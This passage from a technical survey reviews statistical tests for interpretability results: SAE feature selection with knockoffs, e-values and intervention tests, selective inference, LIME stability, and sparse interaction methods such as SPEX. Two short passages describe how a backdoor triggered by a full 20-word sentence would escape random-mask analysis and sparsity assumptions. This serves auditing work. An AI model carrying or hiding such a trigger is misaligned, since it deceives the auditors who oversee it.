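Because of the 1 on the left, this rule selects either no features or at least $1/q$ of them. With a target of 10%, the minimum is ten, so the rule is no use to an auditor who expects five.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to an existing SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs an estimate of the correlations between all candidates. Because 4,096 sentences are too few to estimate these for 32,768 features, the test included only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With lasso-penalized logistic regression and a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The rule implies that at most 11 features had a $W$ of $-0.158$ or lower.

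The copies came from a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the features, which poorly matches activations that are mostly zero. The feature with the third-highest $W$ was active on only 5% of the sentences, but a normal copy of it would be non-zero on practically all of them and often negative. Swapping the two would visibly change the data. Without the exchange property, nothing guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores below its copy half the time, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%. One could measure the true FDR by attaching artificial labels to the same activations, so that the relevant features are known.

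Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't support the second half of this. Suppose two features both respond to praise and are nearly always active together. Each adds little once the other is in the model, so the test may select only one of them, or neither. The reported statistics also suggest that it missed some relevant features. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive $W$ and 180 did not. Irrelevant features should have positive and negative values equally often, so there should be at most about 360 of them, which leaves at least 150 relevant ones. (This calculation also relies on the copies being adequate.)

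The paper also overinterprets two other results. It describes the features with the most negative $W$ as actively misleading, but under the method's assumptions, half of all irrelevant features are expected to have negative values. It also reports that the average $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of the others. Part of this gap arises because the threshold selects the largest values. Even if all the values were normally distributed noise, the average of the top quarter would be about twice the average size of the rest.

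The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new sentences. The copies are random and the study used one seed, so another draw could have produced a different list. An FDR of 10% is an average over repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false.

The null hypothesis matters more than any of this for a claim about the model. It states that a feature does not help predict a sentence's label, given the other 511 features. The test does not involve Pythia's output, so a feature can pass because it follows the sentiment of the text, even if the network's later layers do not use it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features need not be causally important.

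### When every concept is slightly relevant

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) had already applied knockoffs to image classifiers in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*. They learned the concepts on one part of their images and selected among them on the other, so their guarantee holds even though the concepts came from data. A concept counts as false if its weight is exactly zero in the best linear prediction of the class from all the concepts. They also considered knockoff copies generated by a neural network, which can imitate concept scores that aren't normally distributed.

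When concepts were learned in standard ways, the method selected more than 80% of them. Xu and colleagues explain that almost every learned concept depends a little on the class, so almost no weight is exactly zero. The test worked as intended, but a list that includes most of the concepts explains very little. They therefore change the concepts by adding a penalty during training that pushes most of the prediction weights to zero. The penalty makes the concepts depend on the labels, which is harmless here because the selection uses other images.

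*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) proves that more data make this problem worse. It studies randomised experiments whose outcome is a picture or video, and uses an SAE to find what the treatment changed. The null hypothesis for a feature is that the treatment doesn't affect its average activation. If a feature for some other concept responds even slightly to the real effect, this null is false, and with enough data any test will reject it. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because its cut-off stays fixed while the z-scores grow with the square root of the sample size. If the treatment shifts a feature by 1% of a standard deviation, a million observations give an expected z-score of 5, which is above the auditor's cut-off of 4.8. A million tokens are easy to get from a language model, though tokens from the same text aren't independent.

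Neural Effect Search instead selects one feature at a time. It tests all the features with a Bonferroni correction, keeps the one with the largest effect, and then retests the rest among observations with similar values of the features it has already kept. A feature that differed only because of the first effect should now show no difference. The search stops when no remaining feature is significant. If the SAE already nearly separates the effects, the search provably returns one feature per real effect, given enough data.

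Mencattini and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, with a simulated treatment that changed two attributes. As the sample grew, every method found both effects, but the standard tests also reported a growing number of other features. Even when given the correct number of effects, the standard methods usually found the stronger one and then a second feature that reflected the same effect. In a real experiment, this could lead researchers to report a drug's main benefit twice and miss a side effect.

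They also analysed 44 videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a treatment. The search returned two of 4,608 features. One responded to grooming, and biologists who annotated the videos by hand had already found that the treatment affected grooming. The other responded to a coloured mark in the background that happened to coincide with the treatment in this small experiment. The agreement on grooming is encouraging, but they dropped the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small, so the error guarantee doesn't apply. At the 5% level, an uncorrected test passes about 230 of 4,608 unaffected features on average, and the search picks its first feature from those that pass.

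### Allowing a few mistakes

Economists have used SAEs in a similar way to find differences between groups of texts. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, limits the $k$-FWER, for a small $k$ that the researcher chooses. The method records whether each feature was active anywhere in each text and computes a z-score for each feature. To set the cut-off, it simulates noise by multiplying each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all features to preserve the correlations between them. It repeats this 10,000 times and sets the cut-off at the value that the $k$-th largest simulated z-score exceeds in 5% of repetitions.

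One application uses an experiment that showed people different versions of a political tweet and asked them to explain its author's motives. The test covered 1,033 answers and 12,005 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the null hypothesis is that the version of the tweet doesn't change the probability that an answer activates it. With $k=1$, two features passed, with z-scores of 4.8 and 5.0. With $k=5$, eleven passed, and the weakest had a z-score of 3.9.

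For the longer list, the probability of including five or more false features is guaranteed to be at most 5%, so four of the eleven could be false without violating the guarantee. Seven of the eleven descriptions mention articles, so the list also contains fewer separate findings than it seems to. A language model wrote the descriptions from the answers that activated each feature most, and the error rate doesn't cover their accuracy.

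The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the theory requires

$$\frac{k^8 \log^5(pn)}{n} \to 0$$

for $p$ features and $n$ texts (leaving out a factor for the size of the data's tails). In this experiment, the expression is about 1,100 even with $k=1$, and $k=5$ multiplies it by almost 400,000. Such conditions are usually far stricter than necessary, and the cut-off may well be accurate. But the theorem gives little reassurance at this sample size. Since the experimenters assigned the tweets at random, shuffling the assignments would be a good check on the cut-off.

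Carlson's other application is a survey in which 503 people explained the causes of inflation. Of 3,915 features, 818 passed the test, whose null hypothesis is that a feature has zero probability of being active in an answer. A single active answer disproves that, and Carlson had already removed the features that were never active, so all 3,915 null hypotheses were false before the test began. The confidence intervals are more useful than this count. For example, the interval for the share of answers that activate a feature for political commentary is 84% to 94%.

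*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that uses held-out data instead of a corrected cut-off. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe each feature. Each description becomes a hypothesis, which the researcher then checks on held-out texts. One such hypothesis is that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised. Mencattini and colleagues object that the method has no procedure for testing the significance of what it finds. This is a fair criticism of the selection step, but a test on the held-out texts is still valid if it corrects for the number of hypotheses tested.

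Putting the hypothesis into words also lets someone test it without the SAE, by reading new headlines and labeling those that mention surprise. The result then doesn't depend on whether another seed would have produced the same feature. This works for claims about headlines, but testing a claim about what a network represents still requires the feature.

### Testing whether the network uses a feature

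All the tests so far test for an association between features and something outside the network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why an association can't establish what happens when someone changes a feature. Suppose two features are always active together with equal strength. The network might use only the first, only the second, or both, and its activations and outputs on ordinary text would be the same in every case. Removing one of the features would reveal the difference. The paper's general result is that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, data on activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

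They checked this with four combinations of model and SAE, choosing features on 7,063 prompts and measuring effects on 1,755 others. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

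When removing a single feature had some effect, a regression on the feature's activation predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the network's gradients. Some of the difference is probably because the regression used only the activation at the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were inactive there. Even so, an FDR guarantee for associations does not replace testing a feature's effect by intervention.

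Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies error control to the interventions themselves. The test compares the network's behaviour on each prompt with and without the feature, and the null hypothesis is that the behaviour doesn't depend on it. The evidence takes the form of an e-value, which *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines as a non-negative quantity $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It follows that

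$$\Pr(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha ,$$

so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

An e-value is like the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a common way of building one in these terms. Suppose the null hypothesis is that removing a feature is as likely to improve an answer as to damage it. A researcher starts with 1 unit of money and bets 40% of her money on "damage" for each new prompt. A win multiplies her money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6, so she gains nothing on average if the null hypothesis is true. If removing the feature damages 80% of answers, she will typically have 20 units after about 18 prompts.

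She can check the total after every prompt and stop whenever she likes, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is still at most 5%. An ordinary p-value doesn't have this guarantee, because if she keeps adding prompts, it will eventually fall below 5% by chance even if the null hypothesis is true.

To test many features at once, Khera uses the e-BH procedure. It keeps the $r$ features with the largest e-values, for the largest $r$ at which the $r$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(r\alpha)$. It limits the FDR however the e-values depend on one another, so it suits SAE features that respond to the same prompts. Khera tried it on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, a task in which the network should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At a 5% FDR target, six of 89 candidate features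 passed, so each needed an e-value of about 297. Reaching that value in the invented bet would take about 34 prompts. Five of the six features had published descriptions that fit the task.

On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure selected no false features in ten runs. It found real features more often when their effects were large, so it may miss those with small effects.

Knockoffs built from a fitted normal distribution selected no features on the same GPT-2 data, but they test association, while Khera's method tests the effect of removal, so the results aren't directly comparable. At a 5% target, the usual knockoff rule selects either no features or at least 20, so it could not have returned a list of six. The e-BH procedure accounts for the choice among the 89 candidates, but not for the earlier step that reduced the dictionary to 89. Its error control holds only if that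 step didn't use the same removal results.

A removal test can also miss a feature that the network uses. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), another study of GPT-2 small on this task, gives a possible example. It examined a feature for cryptographic keys that had stood out in an analysis of the network's mistakes. Removing the feature from 45 prompts about keys didn't support the idea that it caused the mistakes. The feature may have no causal role, or other features active at the same time may have the same effect. Removing one feature at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

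*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also tests the effect of removing features, but uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It covers features that respond to only one vocabulary item, in six models and three families of SAE. It is at least easy to check what each of these features responds to.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the size of an effect that stay valid while a researcher monitors an experiment. The researcher first defines a score between 0 and 1, the inputs, and the interventions to average over. With a sample size fixed in advance at 1,000 interventions, a simple 95% interval is the average score plus or minus 0.043. An interval that allows checking after every intervention is wider, at plus or minus 0.095. In Asiaee's experiments,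 a version based on betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than the simple one because it adapts to how much the scores vary. The researcher can also test likely failures more often and reweight the results so that the average still refers to the original set of interventions.

### Conditioning on a network's own selection

For claims about a single input, there may be no second sample to test on. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of one input that contributed most to a network's prediction. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) studies such maps for networks that classify recordings of brain activity. The map comes from the same noisy recording the researcher wants to test, so noise can determine which region looks important.

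They solve this with the truncated normal distribution that Lee and colleagues used for the lasso. A network's selection is more complicated than the lasso's, which corresponds to a polyhedron. But the networks in the study are piecewise linear, so a computer can vary the test statistic, hold everything else fixed, and find every interval in which the network would have marked the same region. They compute the p-value from only those intervals. Nishino and colleagues list earlier versions of this approach for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

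The method assumes that the input has normally distributed noise with known covariance. That is reasonable for electrical recordings, but text has no obvious equivalent. The null hypothesis also concerns the recording rather than the network. It is that the average signal is the same in the marked region as in the region the map rates unimportant. A region where high and low voltages alternate could determine the prediction and still have the same average as the rest.

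*Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing importance. The method selects input variables by Shapley value, which here means how much a variable reduces the prediction error, averaged over all subsets of the other variables. The null hypothesis is that, without noise, the variable would not reduce the error when added to any subset of the other selected variables. The p-value accounts for both the selection of variables and the choice of penalty by cross-validation. It comes from a truncated chi distribution because the scores depend on squares of the data.

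In simulations with ten variables and 20 to 60 observations, the exact test's false positive rate stayed near 5%, while an uncorrected test's rate was above 5%. On all eight real datasets with 20 observations, the exact test rejected more often than a test with a Bonferroni correction, in one case 76% of the time compared with 2%. With 60 observations, the Bonferroni test rejected slightly more often on two of the eight.

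This precision depends on the problem being very small. Computing one variable's score requires every subset of the others, which is 512 subsets for ten variables but would be about $10^{154}$ for the 512 SAE features in the film-review study. The regression network also has fixed hidden units, and only its output weights adapt to the data, which makes it possible to write the selection as a list of quadratic inequalities.

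The guarantee covers one selected variable at a time, not the error rate of a whole list. Correlated variables cause a further difficulty, which Shida and colleagues work out for a simple case. If the method selects two correlated variables, each with one hidden unit, their null hypotheses can be identical. A significant result then shows that at least one of the variables matters, but not which.

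### The selections that each test covers

None of the SAE tests checks whether the encoder chose the right active set for an input. They treat each activation as a measurement. This doesn't invalidate the error rate, but if a feature stays at zero when its concept is present, the test counts the concept as absent. Most of the tests also take an existing dictionary as given, so their guarantees apply to the directions in that dictionary.

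In the table, "covered" means that the stated error rate accounts for the choice being made using data, if the test's other assumptions hold. Splitting the data can cover the choice of both the dictionary and the shortlist. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its text to train SAEs on two Pythia models, 20% to score features and 20% to evaluate the selected ones.

| Test | Dictionary | Active set for each input | Shortlist |
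|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* | fixed in advance | taken as given | covered among 512 features |
| Xu and colleagues | covered by separate images | no sparse active set | covered |
| Mencattini and colleagues | trained without using the treatment | taken as given | covered if Bonferroni is used |
| Carlson | fixed in advance | taken as given | covered, allowing up to $k-1$ errors |
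| Movva and colleagues | not needed to test a written hypothesis | not needed | covered by held-out texts |
| Khera | fixed in advance | taken as given | covered among 89 features |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | covered by separate text | taken as given | covered by separate text |
| Nishino and colleagues | none | covered for the marked region of one input | none |
| Shida and colleagues | none | none | covered for one variable at a time |

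## Sparse interactions found by querying a model

The tests in the last section require someone to collect sentences, photographs or transcripts. Another family of methods explains a model's output on a single input, using data the analyst makes herself. She divides the input into $n$ parts, such as the words of a film review, hides a random selection of them behind a placeholder, and records the model's output. After many queries, she fits a sparse function that predicts the output from the list of visible parts. The items in this decomposition are parts of the input, or combinations of parts, rather than directions inside the network, so she can also use the method on a commercial model that she can only query.

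This design avoids much of the trouble with limited data. Each new mask (a choice of what to hide) requires only one query, so the analyst can make the sampling error as small as her query budget allows, and she can always test her results on masks she didn't use to find them. With 20 parts, she could query all 1,048,576 masks, which would leave no sampling error if the model always returns the same output for the same input.

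### A thousand samples can be too few

In practice analysts often stop much earlier. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, studied the consequences for LIME, a widely used method that describes a model near one input by a linear function of a few features. LIME creates random variations of the input by hiding words in a text or changing numbers in a table. It gives more weight to variations close to the original, typically selects a few features with the lasso, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

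Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on the same tumour, with 1,000 new variations each time, and asked for the five most important measurements. Only three measurements came up consistently. In a set of 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the most important measurement just 61% of the time.

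The results were worse for a network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (25 hospital measurements at each of 24 hours). The overlap between the top-five lists of different runs (features on both lists divided by features on at least one) averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features have an overlap of 0.25. Neither the network nor the patient changed between runs, so all of this disagreement is sampling error.

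The remedy, S-LIME, tests each choice the lasso makes. The lasso next adds the feature that correlates most strongly with whatever the current features leave unexplained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, $n$ the number of variations (for this formula only), and $s$ the standard deviation of one variation's contribution to the difference. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

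$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha\, s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% test. The 2 is there because a rerun would have its own sampling error on top of this run's. If the leader fails, S-LIME estimates how many variations it needs and starts again. A difference of 0.5 times $s\sqrt{2/n}$, for example, calls for $(1.645/0.5)^2$, or about 11, times as many.

With up to 10,000 variations, all runs selected the same first four tumour measurements, and the overlap for the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. The runs still differed over two measurements with almost equal effects. With up to 100,000 variations, the sepsis overlaps rose to 1.00 and 0.78. If two features have exactly equal effects, no number of queries can determine their order, so S-LIME stops at a limit the analyst sets.

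S-LIME addresses only sampling error. A different rule for weighting nearby variations can produce a different list, even if both lists are repeatable. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear function of a few features may poorly describe a network that processes hospital data over time.

### Interactions, and two ways to count them

A linear description goes wrong when the effect of one part depends on another. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model gives the following scores (the numbers are invented) when the rest of the sentence stays visible:

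| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| both | 1.5 |

Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 if "fails" is hidden and raises it by 3.5 if "fails" is visible, so its average effect is +1.25. The average effect of "fails" is +0.25. A method that gives each word a single number would score both words as positive, as Kang and colleagues found with standard methods.

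The Harsanyi interaction, a concept from game theory, separates the effect of the pair from the effects of its members. It is also called the Möbius coefficient. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the parts in $T$ are visible, the interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

In the example, "never" has an effect of −1, "fails" has an effect of −2, and the pair has an effect of +4.5. The output on any masked input is the output with everything hidden plus the effects of all combinations that are completely visible, so each effect behaves like a logical AND.

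The Fourier coefficient of a set $T$ is an average over all masks:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

We rebuild an output from these coefficients by adding $F(T)$ if an even number of the parts in $T$ are visible and subtracting it if the number is odd. The pair's coefficient in the example is 4.5/4, or 1.125.

Both transforms turn $2^n$ outputs into $2^n$ coefficients without losing anything, so both decompositions are unique. This is a real advantage over a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. But the two can disagree completely about whether a model is sparse. A model that outputs 1 when four particular parts are all visible, and 0 otherwise, has one non-zero Harsanyi effect and 16 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/16. A model that outputs +1 when an even number of the four parts are visible and −1 otherwise has one Fourier coefficient.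 The conversion formula

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

gives it 16 Harsanyi coefficients (counting the constant), with sizes from 1 to 16.

Whether a model uses few interactions depends on the basis, meaning the set of functions into which we decompose its output. But if no interaction involves more than $d$ parts, changing the basis multiplies the number of interactions by at most $2^d$, which is 8 for interactions of up to three parts.

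Noise affects Harsanyi effects more than Fourier coefficients. A Harsanyi effect of ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent noise in the outputs grows 32-fold, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages outputs over masks. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis partly for this reason. An earlier algorithm from the same group searched for Harsanyi effects and failed in practice because it amplified noise. ANDs are easier to read, though, and the analyst can convert the Fourier coefficients to them afterwards.

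The choice of basis can also matter for safety. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave only when a particular 20-word sentence appears in full. This behavior is one large effect in the Harsanyi basis, but in the Fourier basis it is spread over about a million coefficients, each about a millionth of that size. A random mask that leaves each word visible with probability one half shows the whole sentence about once in a million queries, so an analyst who uses such masks will almost certainly miss the behavior.

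### Finding interactions among a thousand words

A 1,000-word text contains about eight trillion combinations of five words, far too many to give the lasso as candidates. SPEX, an algorithm by Kang and colleagues, avoids listing them. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few parts, and it chooses masks that make the large coefficients easy to locate.

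The method starts with eight random lists of words. For each of the 256 possible selections of these lists, it queries the model with a mask that shows only the words appearing on an odd number of the selected lists. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of a different group of word combinations. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.

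To find out which combination a total belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with certain words switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words were switched. Switching "never" but not "fails" reverses the sign for "never" and for the pair, but not for "fails". For a text of 500 to 900 words, 50 such repetitions give a sequence of signs that identifies the combination. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some wrong signs. In the simplest version, decoding works if the number of words in the combination plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient it has found from the totals that include it. This may leave a single large coefficient in other totals, which SPEX can identify in the same way. It uses three independent sets of lists, so such a text requires $3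 \times 256 \times 51$, or 39,168, queries.

Kang and colleagues don't prove that this method finds the right coefficients, so the evidence for it is experimental. They measured how well each method predicts the output on 10,000 new random masks, using the share of variance explained ($R^2$). They used a small sentiment classifier for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the other two tasks, which involve answering questions about a text.

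| Task and input length | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, SPEX | Coefficients found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

SPEX finds fewer coefficients in longer reviews. This is probably due more to the limited number of queries than to the classifier behaving more simply, since $R^2$ also falls.

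With a fixed vocabulary of overlapping concepts, a good fit did not show that the lasso had selected the right ones. Here it is much better evidence, because the Fourier functions are perpendicular when every mask is equally likely. If $\hat F$ are the estimated coefficients, then

$$\sum_T \left(\hat F(T) - F(T)\right)^2 = (1 - R^2)\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2 .$$

A single missed coefficient could account for at most 3% of the variance when $R^2$ is 0.97, but for up to 29% when $R^2$ is 0.71.

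However, these figures describe heavily masked texts. A random mask nearly always leaves between 440 and 560 words of a 1,000-word review visible, so a decomposition could have a high $R^2$ and still be wrong about the complete review. Kang and colleagues therefore also started from the complete input and removed the parts that each method rated most influential. On long inputs, removing the parts chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods that give each part a single score. Another check used HotpotQA, whose creators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

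Another test used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model has to judge whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and the correct answer is "true". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found an interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because these words recall the familiar version of the puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though it gives another reason not to pull the lever.

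### Using decision trees to save queries

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of queries by assuming a hierarchy in which the subsets of a combination with a large coefficient also have large coefficients. They checked this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. They took the combinations with the largest coefficients and removed one part at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest.

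This hierarchy is partly a result of using the Fourier basis. The AND of four parts has equally large Fourier coefficients for all 16 subsets, so it would score 100%, although its only Harsanyi effect is the one for all four parts together. The finding is useful for designing a search, but it doesn't show that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these keep nearly all the accuracy. ProxySPEX matched the $R^2$ of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and its $R^2$ was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso without interactions. Decision trees learn hierarchical functions well, but ProxySPEX did poorly on an artificial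 function made of ten random five-part combinations without their subsets. Butler and colleagues caution that when the trees predict badly, the interactions they contain may not be the model's.

The parts can also be components of the model. In one experiment they were 96 attention heads from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Butler and colleagues switched off 5,000 random selections of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each selection. They then used the fitted function to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. The ProxySPEX selections were more accurate than the lasso's at every size tested. Testing on separate questions matters here because the analyst didn't generate the history questions. Trying more random selections would give a more precise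 picture of how the heads affect accuracy on the first 120 questions, but not on history questions in general. With 111 questions, the test accuracy also has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

### Are sparse interactions symbolic concepts?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University draws a much stronger conclusion from sparsity. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that well-trained networks encode a small number of symbolic concepts, which they identify with the large Harsanyi effects. They point out that all the Harsanyi effects together exactly reproduce the output on every masked version of the input. This is true of any function, even a table of random numbers, so the claim depends on only a few of the effects being large.

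Ren and colleagues prove this under three conditions. No interaction may involve more than $M$ parts, the output must rise on average as more parts become visible, and it must not fall too sharply when parts are hidden. The first condition alone eliminates nearly all candidates. With 100 parts and $M = 3$, it leaves 166,750 of about $10^{30}$ combinations. In support of this condition, they measured interactions in three language models, including LLaMA-7B, and found that interactions with many parts were usually close to zero. They regard an interaction of 100 parts as a sign of overfitting. That view is sensible for ordinary behaviour, but the condition could also rule out a hidden trigger like the 20-word sentence.

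In experiments with networks for images, tables and three-dimensional shapes, relatively few effects were larger than 5% of the strongest one. But the smaller effects can have a large total. A thousand effects at 4% of the strongest, all with the same sign, add up to 40 times the strongest. A short list of interactions should therefore come with the error of predictions made from that list alone.

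There is also evidence that the same interactions recur across inputs. In a shape classifier, the combination of a motorbike's light and front wheel usually raised the output, and the front wheel together with two parts of the frame usually lowered it. Earlier work by the group found that inputs of the same category share many of their large interactions. The interactions are therefore unlikely to be accidents of single inputs. However, each shape consisted of 2,500 points, and the researchers used parts labelled by people, rather than single points, as the units, so combinations such as "light" and "front wheel" will look like concepts whatever the network does internally.

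A later study from the group extracted interactions shared by different networks. The researchers chose the decompositions to favour shared interactions, so the overlap is weaker evidence than if they had decomposed each network separately. The theorem concerns only how outputs depend on masked inputs, so two networks with the same outputs would have the same "concepts" even if their internal computations were completely different.

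The group's newer decompositions also include OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of their parts is visible. Describing a model that responds to any of four synonyms takes 15 non-zero AND effects but only one OR effect. The group writes the output as a sum of two functions, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$, and decomposes the first into ANDs and the second into ORs. The decomposition is no longer unique, because anything added to one function can be subtracted from the other. The group chooses the split that makes the sum of the absolute effects small, much as the lasso would.

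This criterion can fail to distinguish a model with interactions from one without. Suppose the output is simply the number of visible parts among $a$ and $b$. We can describe it with one separate effect for each part, or with the two interactions "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ or $b$":

$$a + b = (a \text{ and } b) + (a \text{ or } b).$$

Both descriptions have two effects of size 1, so they are equally sparse, but in the first the parts don't interact at all.

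Tuning the split can't make every function look sparse. A table of $2^n$ random outputs needs about $2^n$ non-zero effects under any split. So if twenty effects reproduce a model's output on thousands of masks, the sparsity is a property of the model, even if a different twenty would reproduce the output equally well. A good control would be to run the same tuned procedure on an untrained network and compare the number of effects each network needs.

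### The placeholder

Even effects computed exactly from all $2^n$ masks depend on what the analyst puts in place of a hidden part. Take a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1 in the input being explained. If the placeholder is $b$, the Harsanyi effect of each number alone is $b(1-b)$ and the effect of the pair is $(1-b)^2$. A placeholder of 0 gives the entire effect to the pair, while 0.5 gives each number and the pair an effect of 0.25. Neither answer is wrong, even though the model and input are the same.

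In a table of numbers, the average is at least a natural placeholder for a hidden value, but words have no obvious equivalent. Kang and colleagues replaced hidden words with a token for unknown words and blurred the hidden parts of pictures, while Butler and colleagues set switched-off attention heads to zero and scaled up the remaining ones. The model's training data may contain nothing like a review in which half the words are unknown, so the interactions partly describe how the model responds to unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues mention that their group has used sparsity of interactions to choose placeholder values for computing Shapley values. If an analyst does this, the sparsity of the result is no longer independent evidence about the network.

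An analyst can repeat the analysis with several placeholders and report the interactions that persist. She can also test a finding with an ordinary edit, as Kang and colleagues did when they deleted a sentence from the trolley puzzle.

### Interactions that a second model learns again

An auditor who wants to know how a particular model treats one input only needs to study that model. But people also use models to learn about the world, for example to find out whether older cars of a certain brand have more accidents. They then need to know whether an interaction comes from the process that generated the data or from noise in the training sample. They can't find this out by querying the trained model, because it fitted both.

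Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, approach this by retraining the model without some of its features. Let $\Delta_j$ be the increase in prediction error on new data when the model has to do without feature $j$, and $\Delta_{jk}$ the increase without both $j$ and $k$. The interaction score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}.$$

The score is zero if two features contribute separately. It is positive if they are useful only together, because losing either one then does as much damage as losing both. It is negative if they are near-copies, because the model can do without either one but not both. Little and colleagues present negative scores as a way to detect important correlated features. A pair with both an interaction and a strong correlation could score near zero, because the positive and negative contributions can cancel.

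There are two ways to construct the confidence intervals. The simpler method trains the four models on half of the data, computes the score for each row of the other half, and builds an ordinary confidence interval for the average score. The faster method trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and features, then compares those that left out $j$, $k$ or both. In simulations with a pair that had no interaction, the 90% intervals reached 90% coverage when the sample was large enough. With 50 repetitions per setting, the measured coverage has a standard error of about four percentage points.

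Little and colleagues applied the faster version to ratings of 15,972 cocktails and found significant interactions between triple sec and agave syrup, and between coffee liqueur and espresso. The 200 ingredients form 19,900 pairs, and each interval covers a single pair without correcting for picking out the highest scores. Those scores therefore tend to be overestimates (the winner's curse).

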